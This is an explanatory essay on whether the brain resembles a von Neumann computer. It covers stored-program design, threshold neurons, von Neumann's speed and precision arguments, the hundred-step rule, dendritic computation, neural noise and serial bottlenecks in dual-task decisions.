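# Does the Human Brain Resemble a von Neumann Machine? Emotion, Reasoning and the Expectation of Rational Agents

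## What a von Neumann machine is and what it means to compare the brain with one

A von Neumann machine is a computer in which one processor fetches instructions and data from a shared memory and carries the instructions out in order. The design is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in 1945, and nearly every general-purpose computer since then descends from it. The human brain is an organ of tens of billions of nerve cells that also takes in information, retains some of it and controls what the body does. Scientists have been comparing the two, and disagreeing about the result, for about as long as electronic computers have existed.

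How a system is built, how it reasons, and whether its choices meet a standard of rationality are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the others. A complete wiring diagram of a brain, for example, would not by itself show whether its owner makes consistent choices. People who compare the brain to a computer often treat these questions as one. They reason that if the brain is a computer, and computers follow strict rules, then people should be logical underneath, with emotion as a kind of interference, and an AI system, which does run on a computer, should be even more logical.

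### The machine of 1945

Von Neumann set out the design in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, an unfinished 101-page typescript that began to circulate in June 1945. A group at the University of Pennsylvania was planning the EDVAC as the successor to its ENIAC computer, and von Neumann was a consultant to the group. Two of its members, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, did most of the design work, but the report bore von Neumann's name alone, and people have argued over the label "von Neumann architecture" ever since.

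The machine has a central arithmetic part, which adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and a central control part, which makes the operations happen in the right order. Engineers now call these two together the processor. A memory holds both the instructions and the numbers in use. Input and output parts carry information between the machine and an outside medium such as punched cards or tape. In describing this design, von Neumann likened the arithmetic part, the control and the memory to the nerve cells between the senses and the muscles, and the input and output parts to the sensory and motor nerves.

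The memory is a row of numbered locations, and each location's number is its address. An instruction specifies an operation and the address or addresses it uses. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the example of the ten-digit instruction 6809430217. The first eight digits are two addresses, 6809 and 4302, and the last two, 17, stand for a kind of addition. The machine adds the number at 6809 to the number at 4302 and puts the result back at 4302.

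A smaller, imaginary machine makes the working easier to follow. Its instructions have three digits: the first gives the operation (1 for load, 2 for add, 3 for store) and the other two give an address. At the start its memory looks like this:

| Address | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | load the number at address 20 |
| 1 | 221 | add the number at address 21 |
| 2 | 322 | store the result at address 22 |
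| 20 | 6 | data |
| 21 | 7 | data |
| 22 | 0 | room for the result |

The processor has two small stores. The program counter holds the address of the next instruction, and the accumulator holds the number being worked on. The counter starts at 0. The control fetches 120 from address 0 and moves the counter on to 1. It splits 120 into the operation 1 and the address 20, and copies the 6 at address 20 into the accumulator. That completes one turn of the fetch-and-execute cycle. On the second turn the control fetches 221, moves the counter on to 2, and has the arithmetic part add the 7 from address 21, which brings the accumulator to 13. On the third turn it fetches 322 and copies the 13 to address 22. Adding the two numbers has taken six trips to the memory, three for instructions and three for data.

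By default, the control moves up through the addresses one at a time. Von Neumann (1958) described two exceptions in *The Computer & the Brain*. A "transfer" sends the control to some other address. A "conditional transfer" sends it to one address if a certain number is negative and to another if it is not. A conditional transfer lets a short program repeat itself until some condition holds, and most of the power of computers comes from such repetition.

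Nothing in the imaginary machine's memory marks 221 as an instruction, so a program can treat it as a number. If another instruction adds 1 to the contents of address 1, the 221 there becomes 222, and on the next pass the machine adds the number at address 22 instead. By repeating these steps, a few instructions can work through a list of a thousand numbers. In a stored program, instructions sit in memory in the same form as data, so the machine can read and change them like data. Older machines often had what von Neumann called plugged control, in which cables between physical components expressed the problem and had to be rearranged for a new one. A stored-program machine expresses the problem in the contents of its memory.

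### The neuron and the threshold unit

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body and a fibre, the axon, along which it sends brief electrical impulses. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where it acts on other neurons. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, or send an impulse of its own, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely to. The neuron fires when enough excitation arrives within a short time to pass its threshold. In the simple picture, it fires fully or not at all.

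Two years before the EDVAC report, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) expressed this picture mathematically in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They made five assumptions. A neuron's activity is all or none. To fire, it needs a fixed number of synapses to be active at nearly the same moment, regardless of its previous activity. The only significant delay is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The structure of the net does not change with time.

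On these terms time advances in steps of one synaptic delay, a little over half a millisecond by their figures, and each neuron becomes a unit whose output is 1 or 0. Write x₁ to xₙ for the unit's excitatory inputs at step t, and θ for its threshold. Then the output y is

y(t + 1) = 1 if x₁(t) + … + xₙ(t) ≥ θ and no inhibitory input is active; otherwise y(t + 1) = 0.

A unit with two inputs and a threshold of 2 computes "and", because it fires only if both inputs are active. With a threshold of 1, it computes "or".

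Binary addition gives a more useful example. To add 011 and 011 (three and three), one works from the right. The first column holds 1 and 1, which makes two, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The second column holds 1, 1 and the carried 1, which makes three, so one writes 1 and carries 1. The third holds only the carried 1, so one writes 1 and carries nothing. The answer is 110, or six. Each column has three digits to add, two from the numbers and one from the carry, and von Neumann pointed out that the new carry digit is 1 exactly when a majority of the three are 1s. A threshold unit with three excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 computes the new carry digit in a single step. The imaginary machine above would have to load the first digit, add the second, add the third, and then test the total.

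The digit that one writes down is harder to get. It must be 1 when one of the three digits is 1, 0 when two are, and 1 again when all three are. No single unit can do this, because a unit that fires for any one active input also fires for any two. Two layers suffice. Let a second unit, with a threshold of 1, receive the three digits one step late, so that they arrive together with the output of the carry unit, and let the carry unit act on it through two inhibitory synapses, each of which raises its threshold by 1. When the carry unit is silent, one active digit is enough to fire the second unit. When the carry unit has fired, the threshold stands at 3 and all three digits must be active. (This is a milder kind of inhibition than the total block among the five assumptions, but McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets with either kind can do the same things, though perhaps not in the same time.)

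Every unit in a net of this sort works at every step, but even parallel hardware must compute results in order when one depends on another. In addition, for example, each column needs the carry from the column before it, so a long sum takes many steps however many units there are.

McCulloch and Pitts proved two general results about nets without loops. A formula of elementary logic can describe the behavior of any such net, and for any formula of the right kind there is a net that behaves as it describes. The main restriction is that a unit cannot fire when nothing has excited it. They illustrated the method with an illusion in which a cold object produces a sensation of heat if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it touches the skin for longer. Their net has a heat receptor, a cold receptor, and two neurons whose firing represents the sensations of heat and cold. The "heat"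 neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. A brief cold touch therefore produces the wrong sensation because of how the units are connected, even though each unit works correctly.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons don't always behave as their model assumes. Thresholds change with recent activity, and learning permanently alters a net. They showed that a fictitious net with fixed connections could reproduce the behaviour of a net that changes, but warned that neither of them considered this formal equivalence "a factual explanation" of what happens in nervous tissue. Many people who have since compared brains with computers have been less careful about this distinction.

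In the EDVAC report, von Neumann drew on this work by describing the computer's circuits as networks of McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neurons. This let him work out the machine's logic without going into the electrical behaviour of vacuum tubes. The first borrowing was therefore from the brain, or at least from a drastic simplification of it, to the computer. Some of the likeness that people later found between computer parts and neurons came from von Neumann's own description.

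### The four features at stake

The comparison depends on four features of the von Neumann machine: serial operation, deterministic operation, a memory separate from the processor, and a stored program.

Serial operation means doing one thing after another, while parallel operation means doing many at the same time. Von Neumann traced the need for a large memory to serial operation. A digital machine of his day typically had one component for each basic operation, such as a single adder, and since every addition had to pass through it, intermediate results had to be stored. Operators of the analog machines of the time instead used as many adding and integrating devices as the calculation required and connected them to match its structure. A net of threshold units is closer to that arrangement. Present-day computers have also moved some way towards it, with several processors on a chip and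 special hardware that does thousands of multiplications at once, so the pure von Neumann machine is now something of an ideal type.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, whereas a stochastic system's output can vary by chance. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, used the name "automatic machine" for a device whose configuration at each stage completely determines its next move, and contrasted it with "choice machines", whose configuration determines the move only in part. In 1950 Turing described digital computers with a random element, which might have an instruction to throw a die and store the result. An onlooker cannot normally tell whether a machine has such an element, because a deterministic machine that uses the digits of π can produce much the same effect. Similarly, someone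 who answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday may have a stochastic brain, or may be in a different state on Tuesday because they have already heard the question.

A von Neumann machine stores numbers in its memory and operates on them in a separate processor. The nets of McCulloch and Pitts have no such division. They can store information about the past through activity that keeps circulating around a loop of neurons or through lasting changes at the synapses, and in both cases the same parts also do the computing.

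A net of threshold units has no stored program. What it does depends on its connections and thresholds, and changing what it does requires altering them, much as the operators of a plugged machine had to move the cables. A plugged machine could be serial and deterministic and have a separate memory, lacking only the stored program. The four features can therefore occur separately, so evidence that the brain has one of them is not by itself evidence that it has the others.

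Anyone who holds that the brain is a von Neumann machine is committed to all four, but the claim that the brain computes requires much less, roughly that it transforms signals which stand for something into other such signals, by rules. The threshold net shows that the second claim can be true where the first is false, because the carry unit computes without a program, an address or a processor. Von Neumann himself accepted only the weaker claim. He called the nervous system a computing machine "in the proper sense" but argued that it uses "a radically different system of notation" from that of ordinary arithmetic. Some critics reject even the weaker claim.

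People at the time were impressed that computers and the nervous system are both electrical, but Turing called this "only a very superficial similarity". Charles Babbage had designed a digital computer in the nineteenth century that would have run on wheels and cards instead of electricity, and chemical processes matter at least as much as electrical ones in the nervous system. Turing advised looking for mathematical analogies of function instead.

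### One machine can imitate another

Turing also proved a result that limits how much anyone can infer from a machine's design. He explained it in 1950 with the example of a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. A small table describes the wheel completely. It lists the next position for each current position and lever setting, and the position in which the lamp is on. A digital computer with that table in its memory can look up what the wheel would do and give the same output. To imitate another device, it needs another table but no new hardware. Turing called computers universal machines for this reason. He confined the result to devices that move between distinct states, and required that the computer have enough storage and be fast enough.

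Von Neumann described how one real computer can imitate another whose instructions differ. The programmer gives the first machine a set of instructions to examine each order written for the second, identify it, and carry out its own steps to produce the same effect. He called such a set of instructions a "short code". The name comes from the original purpose of short codes, which was to save programmers labour by letting them write one order for the imitated machine in place of a long series of orders for the real one.

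The same trick lets a serial machine imitate a parallel one. To imitate the carry unit, a von Neumann machine adds the three digits, subtracts 2, and uses a conditional transfer to write 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is not. For a net of a million units it does the like a million times, and keeps the new outputs apart from the old until it has dealt with every unit. Then it begins the next step. The outputs are those of the net, though they come later. There is also a result in the other direction. McCulloch and Pitts remarked that a net of their neurons, if it has a tape and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is the imaginary device of the 1936 paper, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape under a fixed table of rules.)

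The design of the hardware therefore does not determine how the system running on it behaves. The processor in the imaginary machine above adds without error, but a program running on it can still produce wrong sums. Turing seems to give an example in his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but a machine that played his game well would have to make errors of that kind.

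Language models are a present-day example of systems whose hardware doesn't reveal how well they reason. A language model is an AI system that its developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as an assistant. It runs on digital computers and every step is arithmetic, but what it writes depends on billions of numbers set during training, so nobody could tell from the design of the chips whether its arguments will be sound. We also can't infer how well people reason from whether their brains are von Neumann machines. Someone whose brain was one might still reason badly, and someone whose brain had none of the four features might be perfectly consistent.

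However, imitation only reproduces a system's output. Two systems that give identical answers may still differ in how long they take, how much energy they use and what happens when a part breaks. Finding out how the brain is built therefore requires evidence such as delays, errors under load and the effects of injury, or study of the tissue itself. If some of what the brain does depends on quantities that vary continuously, a digital machine can only approximate it, though perhaps very closely.

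### Emotion, motivated reasoning and rational agents

An emotion is a state such as fear, anger or joy that arises when something matters to a person. It usually involves a feeling, changes in the body, such as a faster pulse, and a readiness to act. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of emotion that can affect a judgement. An integral emotion comes from what is being judged, as when a climber's fear of a ledge affects the decision whether to cross it. An incidental emotion comes from something else, as when a teacher marks an essay while still angry from a recent quarrel with a neighbour.

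Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion that the reasoner has a motive to reach, such as comfort, self-regard, money or loyalty to a group. For example, a smoker might search a lung cancer study for flaws that they would overlook in a study with a welcome result. Each step may be skilful, but the reasoning is motivated because the wanted conclusion affects which steps the reasoner takes and where they stop. Strong emotion often accompanies motivated reasoning, though a person can also do it calmly, as a hired advocate does.

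To economists and decision theorists, a rational agent is one whose choices are consistent enough to be described as maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A gamble with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent prefers it to a sure outcome worth 4. Utilities are not necessarily amounts of money, and they reflect the agent's own preferences, which need not be selfish.

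This standard applies to the pattern of an agent's choices, not to how the agent arrives at them, so an agent may meet it without calculating anything or fail it despite calculating carefully. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea fails it, however calmly he explains these preferences, because no assignment of values to the drinks fits all three. Decision theorists have reduced the required consistency to a short list of axioms. One of them rules out circular preferences like these, and none refers to emotion.

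## Von Neumann's own comparison of neurons with computer parts

In 1945 von Neumann used an idealised neuron to describe a computer. In the 1950s he used what engineers had learned from computers to draw conclusions about the brain. He was preparing this work as lectures for Yale University at the time of his final illness, and Yale University Press published the unfinished text in 1958, after his death, as *The Computer & the Brain*. He began by comparing what physiologists knew about the speed, size and energy use of a neuron with the same figures for a vacuum tube or a transistor, and then asked how a large machine made of such parts would have to be organised.

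### Speed, size and energy

A pulse takes only a few ten-thousandths of a second to cross a synapse and trigger one in the next neuron, but a neuron that has just fired needs time to recover. Von Neumann put full recovery at about 0.015 seconds, though a strong enough stimulus can make the neuron fire again after about 0.005 seconds. He judged the speed of a machine part by how soon it could be used again, so he gave the neuron a reaction time of about 10⁻² seconds. By the same measure, the tubes and transistors of his day took 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds, which made them 10⁴ to 10⁵ times as fast.

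Neurons were far smaller than computer parts and used far less energy. The brain fills about a litre, and physiologists then estimated that it held about 10¹⁰ neurons, which leaves about 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres for each. A tube or transistor, packed as tightly as engineers could manage, took up 10 to 100 cubic centimetres. Von Neumann estimated that the brain uses about 10 watts, or 10⁻⁹ watts per neuron. A transistor used about a tenth of a watt and a tube 5 to 10 watts. He put the neuron's advantage at a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ in both size and energy use.

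Dividing this advantage by the disadvantage in speed gives a factor of about 10⁴, so in the same space, or using the same energy, neurons could perform about ten thousand times as many elementary actions per second as the artificial parts.

### Why brains should be parallel and machines serial

Von Neumann expected large natural automata, such as the nervous system, to be highly parallel, and large artificial ones to do one or a few things at a time. Neurons are slow, but they are small and use little energy, so a great many can work at once. The computer parts he compared them with were faster but bulkier and used more power, so a machine would have fewer of them and use each one for many steps in succession.

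He then warned against taking the factor of 10⁴ at face value, because parallel and serial operation are not freely interchangeable. Some operations have to wait for the results of others, as with the carries in binary addition. For example, the obvious way to add 1,024 numbers is to keep a running total. This takes 1,023 additions, each of which needs the previous total, so extra adders would stand idle. A programmer could use them by having the machine add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on. With enough adders, this takes ten rounds. Other calculations cannot be rearranged this way. Going from parallel to serial also requires extra memory for the intermediate results. Von Neumann concluded that the brain and the computer probably differ in the whole logic of their procedures, and that the computer would need more memory for comparable work.

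Estimates for the brain have changed far less since then than the figures for computers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) gives about 16 billion neurons for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* gives close to 100 billion for the whole brain, ten times von Neumann's number. The usual estimate of the brain's power use is now about 20 watts. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* puts the highest firing rate at about 1,000 pulses a second and the fastest synaptic transmission at about a millisecond, which makes the brain's basic operations some 10 million times slower than a computer's.

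Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many companies have used to train AI systems, has about 80 billion transistors on roughly eight square centimetres of silicon and draws up to 700 watts.

| | Brain, 1958 figures | Computers, 1958 figures | Brain, recent figures | Computers, recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before a part can act again | 10⁻² s | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ s | 10⁻³ s at best | 10⁻¹⁰ s |
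| Number of active parts | 10¹⁰ | 3,000 to 30,000 | nearly 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ on one chip |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ W | 0.1 to 10 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ W | 10⁻⁸ W |

The neuron's advantage in energy has shrunk from a factor of at least 10⁸ to about 40, and in size the transistor is now far ahead. Von Neumann's argument still works if one puts in the new numbers, but half of its conclusion changes. Once transistors were small and cheap, engineers had the same reason to use many at once that he had found in the nervous system, and the H100 has thousands of arithmetic units working side by side. (It still runs stored programs and keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic units, so it has given up one feature of the von Neumann machine and kept others.)

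His conclusion about the brain still holds, and anatomy directly supports it. Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* quotes the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland on the optic nerve, which delivers almost a million signals to its target at once. When the Churchlands made the comparison in 1990, a desktop computer took in 8, 16 or 32 elements at once.

### The argument from precision

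Most engineering data are accurate to three or four digits at best, and nobody needs answers more exact than that. Yet the computers of the 1950s worked with ten or twelve digits, and experience showed that they needed that many. A computer breaks a problem into a long chain of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and each step can introduce a small error. If these errors were random and simply added up, they would grow as the square root of the number of steps. It would then take about 10¹⁸ steps for errors in the twelfth decimal to reach the third, and the longest calculations of the time had about 10¹⁰.

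The main problem, von Neumann explained, is that later steps can magnify earlier errors. If each step enlarges the existing error by 5 per cent, 425 steps enlarge it about a billion times (1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 10⁹), so an error in the twelfth decimal place reaches the third.

The nervous system seems to face problems of the same kind. It has to keep the body's temperature, pressures and chemistry steady, tasks a human designer would state in numbers. By analogy with computers, one would expect it to need ten or twelve decimals too. Von Neumann thought this conclusion worth working out because of its "absolute implausibility", given what physiologists knew about nerve signals. A nerve fibre signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires. Stronger light or pressure makes the neuron fire again sooner after each pulse, and the frequency is usually between 50 and 200 pulses per second.

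Von Neumann credited the nervous system with a precision of only two or three decimals and remarked that no known computer could work reliably with so little. Suppose a neuron fires steadily 100 times a second, and the next stage has to work out this rate by counting pulses. In 0.1 seconds it counts 10 pulses and can reliably detect only differences of about 10 per cent in the rate. Counting for a full second gives 100 pulses and reduces this limit to 1 per cent, or two decimals. A third decimal takes ten seconds. Twelve decimals would require 10¹² pulses, which would take more than 300 years.

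This kind of signal is less precise but more reliable. If one pulse out of 100 goes missing, the stage that counts pulses for a second gets 99, an error of 1 per cent. A computer would write 100 in binary as 1100100, or 64 + 32 + 4. If the leading 1 is lost, the number becomes 0100100, or 36. Binary is much more compact, using seven digits where the nerve needs a hundred pulses, but its digits have very unequal weights, so an error in one of the larger ones can badly distort the number. Von Neumann called the brain's notation statistical because the meaning lies in the average rate of pulses, not in the exact position of any one pulse. He added that other statistical properties might also carry information, such as correlations between the pulses in neighbouring fibres.

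Some writers disagree about whether such a system is digital or analog. A digital signal takes one of a few separate values, while an analog signal varies continuously. In their foreword to the second edition of the book, the Churchlands called the brain "a massively parallel analog machine". Understanding Society objects that this is more the Churchlands' view than von Neumann's, and von Neumann's text supports the objection. He called the nervous system digital at first sight, since a pulse is either there or not, and thought its digital character was probably primary. He also described the system as mixed, because pulses make a muscle contract or a gland release a chemical, both of which happen by degrees, and receptors that sense the result then start new pulses.

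Von Neumann concluded from this low precision that the brain must use short chains of calculation, with less "logical and arithmetical depth" than people are used to in mathematics. If a calculation starts with only two or three decimals of precision, a long chain of steps that magnify errors will soon leave nothing but error. His example was the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which considerably reorganises the image before sending it into the optic nerve, using only three synapses in succession, or three logical steps.

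This argument is sound for calculations that run from start to finish without correction, but the nervous system corrects much of what it does as it goes. A person reaching for a cup watches their hand and adjusts, rather than computing the whole movement in advance to twelve decimals, and each look removes some of the accumulated error. A thermostat can work with a crude thermometer for the same reason. So the low precision of nerve signals rules out long uncorrected chains of arithmetic, but it leaves open whether the brain uses long chains that are corrected along the way.

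The argument also does not limit the arithmetic a person can do. With pencil, paper and enough time, a person can carry a long division to twelve decimals using the same imprecise neurons. Von Neumann allowed for this by suggesting that our mathematics may be a secondary language built on the brain's own, much as a short code lets one computer behave like another. We could then learn little about the brain's own language from the outward form of mathematics.

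### The hundred-step rule

In 1982 the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard argued from the speed of neurons alone that the brain computes in short chains of steps. Researchers had modeled the mind almost entirely on serial computers. Feldman and Ballard instead proposed massively parallel "connectionist" models, in which many simple units act on one another through their connections.

People can do many tasks, such as recognising and naming a familiar object, in a few hundred milliseconds. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. If the whole task takes 500 milliseconds and each neuron takes 5, at most 100 neurons can act one after another between stimulus and response. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* calls this limit the "hundred-step-rule" and reports that the best AI programs for comparable tasks needed millions of steps. The imaginary machine described earlier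 made six trips to its memory to add two numbers. If its parts were as slow as neurons, it could do about sixteen such additions in the time a person needs to recognise a cup.

The rule limits the number of sequential steps but not the number of neurons that can work at each step. If millions of neurons take part in each of a hundred steps, they can perform hundreds of millions of operations, and experience with computer models suggests that this may be enough. Thomas and McClelland (2025), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, trace the approach to the observation that large networks of fairly simple units can solve some complex tasks in a modest number of sequential steps.

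Neuron speed also limits how much information one neuron can send another. At 50 to 200 pulses per second, a neuron sends between 5 and 20 pulses in a tenth of a second, which gives 16 possible counts, or four bits. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* likewise puts the limit at a few bits and infers that neurons cannot send one another complex structures as messages, so most of the information must be in the connections.

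Together, the two arguments raise a problem with counting pulses. If every stage had to count a single neuron's pulses for a tenth of a second before passing on the result, a half-second act would have time for five stages, not a hundred. The usual solution is for each stage to pool the pulses of many neurons. A hundred neurons that each fire 100 times a second, out of step, send 100 pulses in 0.01 seconds, so the next stage gets its two decimals a hundred times sooner than it would from one neuron. Parallel operation then makes up for the parts' imprecision as well as their slowness.

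Two cautions apply to the rule. Neurons have no common clock, so one group can start to respond before the group that feeds it has settled, and neighbouring cells can influence each other in the meantime. "A hundred steps" is therefore a rough measure of time more than a count of anything. The rule also covers only quick acts. Someone who works at a sum for a minute has time for 12,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and a serial procedure could fit in that easily. (Some experiments do point to a stage in human decision-making that handles one task at a time, even in simple decisions.)

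### Computation inside a single neuron

All these estimates treat one neuron as one part, comparable to a tube or transistor, but von Neumann had doubts about this. Many neurons receive synapses from a great many others, and he thought it plausible that firing depends on both how many synapses are active and where they lie on the cell. If so, one should count synapses instead of neurons, which he expected to raise the number of basic parts by a factor of 10 to 100. That factor now looks low. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* gives 15,000 to 30,000 synapses for one pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, where pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons.

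Most of these synapses lie on the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input. In the same layers, human pyramidal cells have about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite on average and rodent ones 5.5, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. Electrical signals weaken as they travel along a dendrite, so distant branches are partly isolated from one another and each can combine its own inputs before the result reaches the cell body. Shapira and colleagues describe simulations that measured the extent of this separation by counting how many independent local electrical spikes the dendrites could produce at once without making the whole neuron fire. The count was about 25 in a human cell and 14 in a rat's.

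One kind of dendritic spike could let a single neuron compute "exclusive or", which no single threshold unit can do. This operation gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is active, and 0 otherwise. The net for binary addition needed a second layer for this reason. Gidon and colleagues, whose work Shapira and colleagues review, studied human tissue removed during surgery and found dendritic spikes that are largest when the stimulus just reaches the threshold and smaller when it is stronger. In their computer model of the cell, one input sets off a large spike in the dendrite, while two inputs together exceed the threshold by enough to damp it. They recorded these spikes in real neurons, but demonstrated "exclusive or" only in the model.

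Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, tried to measure how complex a neuron's computation is. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the final version under a different title in July 2026. They used detailed computer models of 24 neurons (12 human and 12 rat, according to Dolan (2026) in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*). For each neuron, they trained an artificial neural network to use the synaptic inputs to predict the voltage in the cell body and when the neuron would fire. They considered a neuron more complex if it was harder for the network to imitate.

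The score depends on a quantity called AUC, which is the chance that the network rates a moment when the neuron fired as more likely to contain a spike than a moment when it did not. Perfect prediction gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where the group shares its trained networks, gives the formula:

complexity = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

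The denominator is 2. An AUC of 0.9 gives a complexity of 1, and an AUC of 0.99 gives 0.5, because that neuron was easier for the network to copy. Human neurons scored as more complex than rat neurons. The researchers attribute this to human neurons' larger, more branched dendrites and to synapses whose effect rises more steeply with voltage.

It is less clear how much this shows about computing power. The networks imitated simulations of neurons, so the score can only be as good as the simulations, and a system can be hard to predict without doing anything useful. Shapira and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, say that such a measure reflects computing power only "under certain assumptions".

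Whether human neurons outdo those of rats matters little for the comparison with computers, though. If a neuron is more like a small network than a single switch, the brain has many more parts than it has neurons, and most of them work at the same time. Each of the hundred steps might also contain several smaller ones, but the total would then be several hundred, far fewer than the millions that serial programs used.

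### Whether neurons are deterministic

A von Neumann machine always gives the same output for the same input and state. Testing whether a neuron does too requires repeating exactly the same input, which is nearly impossible in a living brain because thousands of synapses act on the cell. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, used slices of rat cortex instead. They blocked the main synaptic receptors with drugs, so that other neurons could hardly affect the one under study, and injected current into it through an electrode.

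They began with a constant current that lasted 0.9 seconds. The number of spikes, or pulses, varied by about 10 per cent from one trial to the next, but their timing became much less consistent as each trial went on. The first spike typically fell within 0.6 milliseconds of its average time, and the last within 31 milliseconds. Then they added rapid random fluctuations to the current, to resemble the input from many synapses, and repeated exactly the same fluctuating current in every trial. The spikes now came at nearly the same moments each time. In the best set of trials from each cell, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a spread of less than a millisecond.

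The difference probably comes from how the cell approaches its threshold. Under a constant current the voltage rises slowly, so a tiny disturbance can shift the time of firing considerably, and these shifts add up from spike to spike. A sudden rise in the current takes the voltage across the threshold quickly, so disturbances affect the timing less. The match was still not perfect, since occasionally a spike appeared, disappeared or shifted by tens of milliseconds.

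The fluctuating current made the cell fire at irregular intervals, but the cell reproduced the pattern when given the same current again. Anyone who saw only one trial could easily have attributed the irregularity to chance. A system can look random and still be close to deterministic, like Turing's machine that uses the digits of π in place of a die.

Such exact timing also weakens one premise of the argument from precision, which considers only average rates. If a neuron can time a spike to within a millisecond, a single spike can fall at any of about 100 distinguishable points in a tenth of a second, which is as precise as counting a hundred pulses over a full second. Mainen and Sejnowski noted that being able to fire this precisely does not prove that the brain uses the precision. Even if it does, neurons still fall short of twelve decimals.

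They had deliberately left out the synapses, where much of the variation arises. Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, in *Noise in the nervous system*, reviewed the evidence on this in 2008. They define noise as random disturbances of signals, and conclude that it has many sources and contributes to variation both in single cells and in behaviour. *Volterra dendritic stimulus processors and biophysical spike generators with intrinsic noise sources* lists several:

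- The ion channels in a neuron's membrane, which are pores that let charged particles through, open and close at random.
- A synapse releases its chemical transmitter in packets, and how many packets a given pulse releases is a matter of probability.
- Other neurons supply a constant background of activity, and the timing of their pulses varies.

Synapses seem to be the main source of randomness in neurons. In the simulated cortex of *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, repeated runs diverged only slightly faster when the modellers made ion channels random as well as synapses. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* also ranks the random arrival of synaptic input first and ion channels second.

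However, "noise" here covers two different things. The flicker of an ion channel and the release of a packet of neurotransmitter depend on the thermal motion of molecules, so even a complete record of every pulse in the brain would not let anyone predict them. This is physical chance in the sense that matters for comparing brains with computers. Background activity comes from neurons involved in other processing, and it looks random only because nobody has measured the state that produces it. A scientist who could record all those neurons might predict much of their effect. The same is true of shifts in attention or motivation. Experimenters can't use behaviour alone to distinguish the two kinds of variation, because they can't return a whole brain to an earlier state.

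The evidence from synapses and ion channels shows that the brain is not strictly deterministic. Computers also contain physical noise, but their circuits keep it from affecting the results. Von Neumann described components that only restore each pulse to its standard strength, shape and timing, so that small disturbances disappear before they can change a digit. A neuron does something similar when it sends out a full-sized pulse, but this does not correct a mistimed pulse or a synapse that releases no transmitter.

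Averaging helps against errors of that kind. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and their errors are independent, the error in their average is a tenth of the error in each. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, a recent mathematical model of cortical circuits, assumes so much redundancy that random variation in firing has a negligible effect on the overall rates. But averaging never removes the error completely, and it does not help when the same disturbance affects all the neurons in a group.

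## Doing two tasks at once: where human thought is serial

Von Neumann expected a brain made of slow neurons to do many things at once, and it mostly does. But when people have to make two quick decisions at nearly the same time, they seem to make them one after the other. This is the best evidence that a parallel brain can produce serial thought.

In the standard experiment, a person has to respond to two stimuli in quick succession, each with its own rule. For example, they might press one of two keys with the right hand depending on a number on a screen, and one of two keys with the left hand depending on the pitch of a tone. The experimenter varies the gap between the stimuli. When the gap is long, the person responds to each about as fast as if it had come alone. When it is short, the first response comes at its usual time but the second comes late, and the shorter the gap, the longer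 the delay. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period, after the much shorter time a neuron needs to recover from a pulse. The delay appears even when the person sees one stimulus and hears the other, and when different parts of the body respond, so competition for the same sense or body part can't explain it.

### The three-stage model

In the 1980s, the psychologist Harold Pashler explained the delay by dividing each task into perception, a central decision about which response to make, and movement. Perception and movement can overlap with any stage of the other task, but the two central decisions can't overlap. This bottleneck delays the second task, because its decision can't start until the first task's decision is finished.

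The model gives a formula for the second response time, RT2, measured from the second stimulus:

RT2 = max(A1 + B1, gap + A2) + B2 + C2 − gap

The second decision can't start until the first decision has ended, at A1 + B1 after the first stimulus, and perception of the second stimulus has finished, at gap + A2. It starts at the later of these two times. The second decision and movement then take B2 + C2. The formula subtracts the gap because RT2 starts at the second stimulus.

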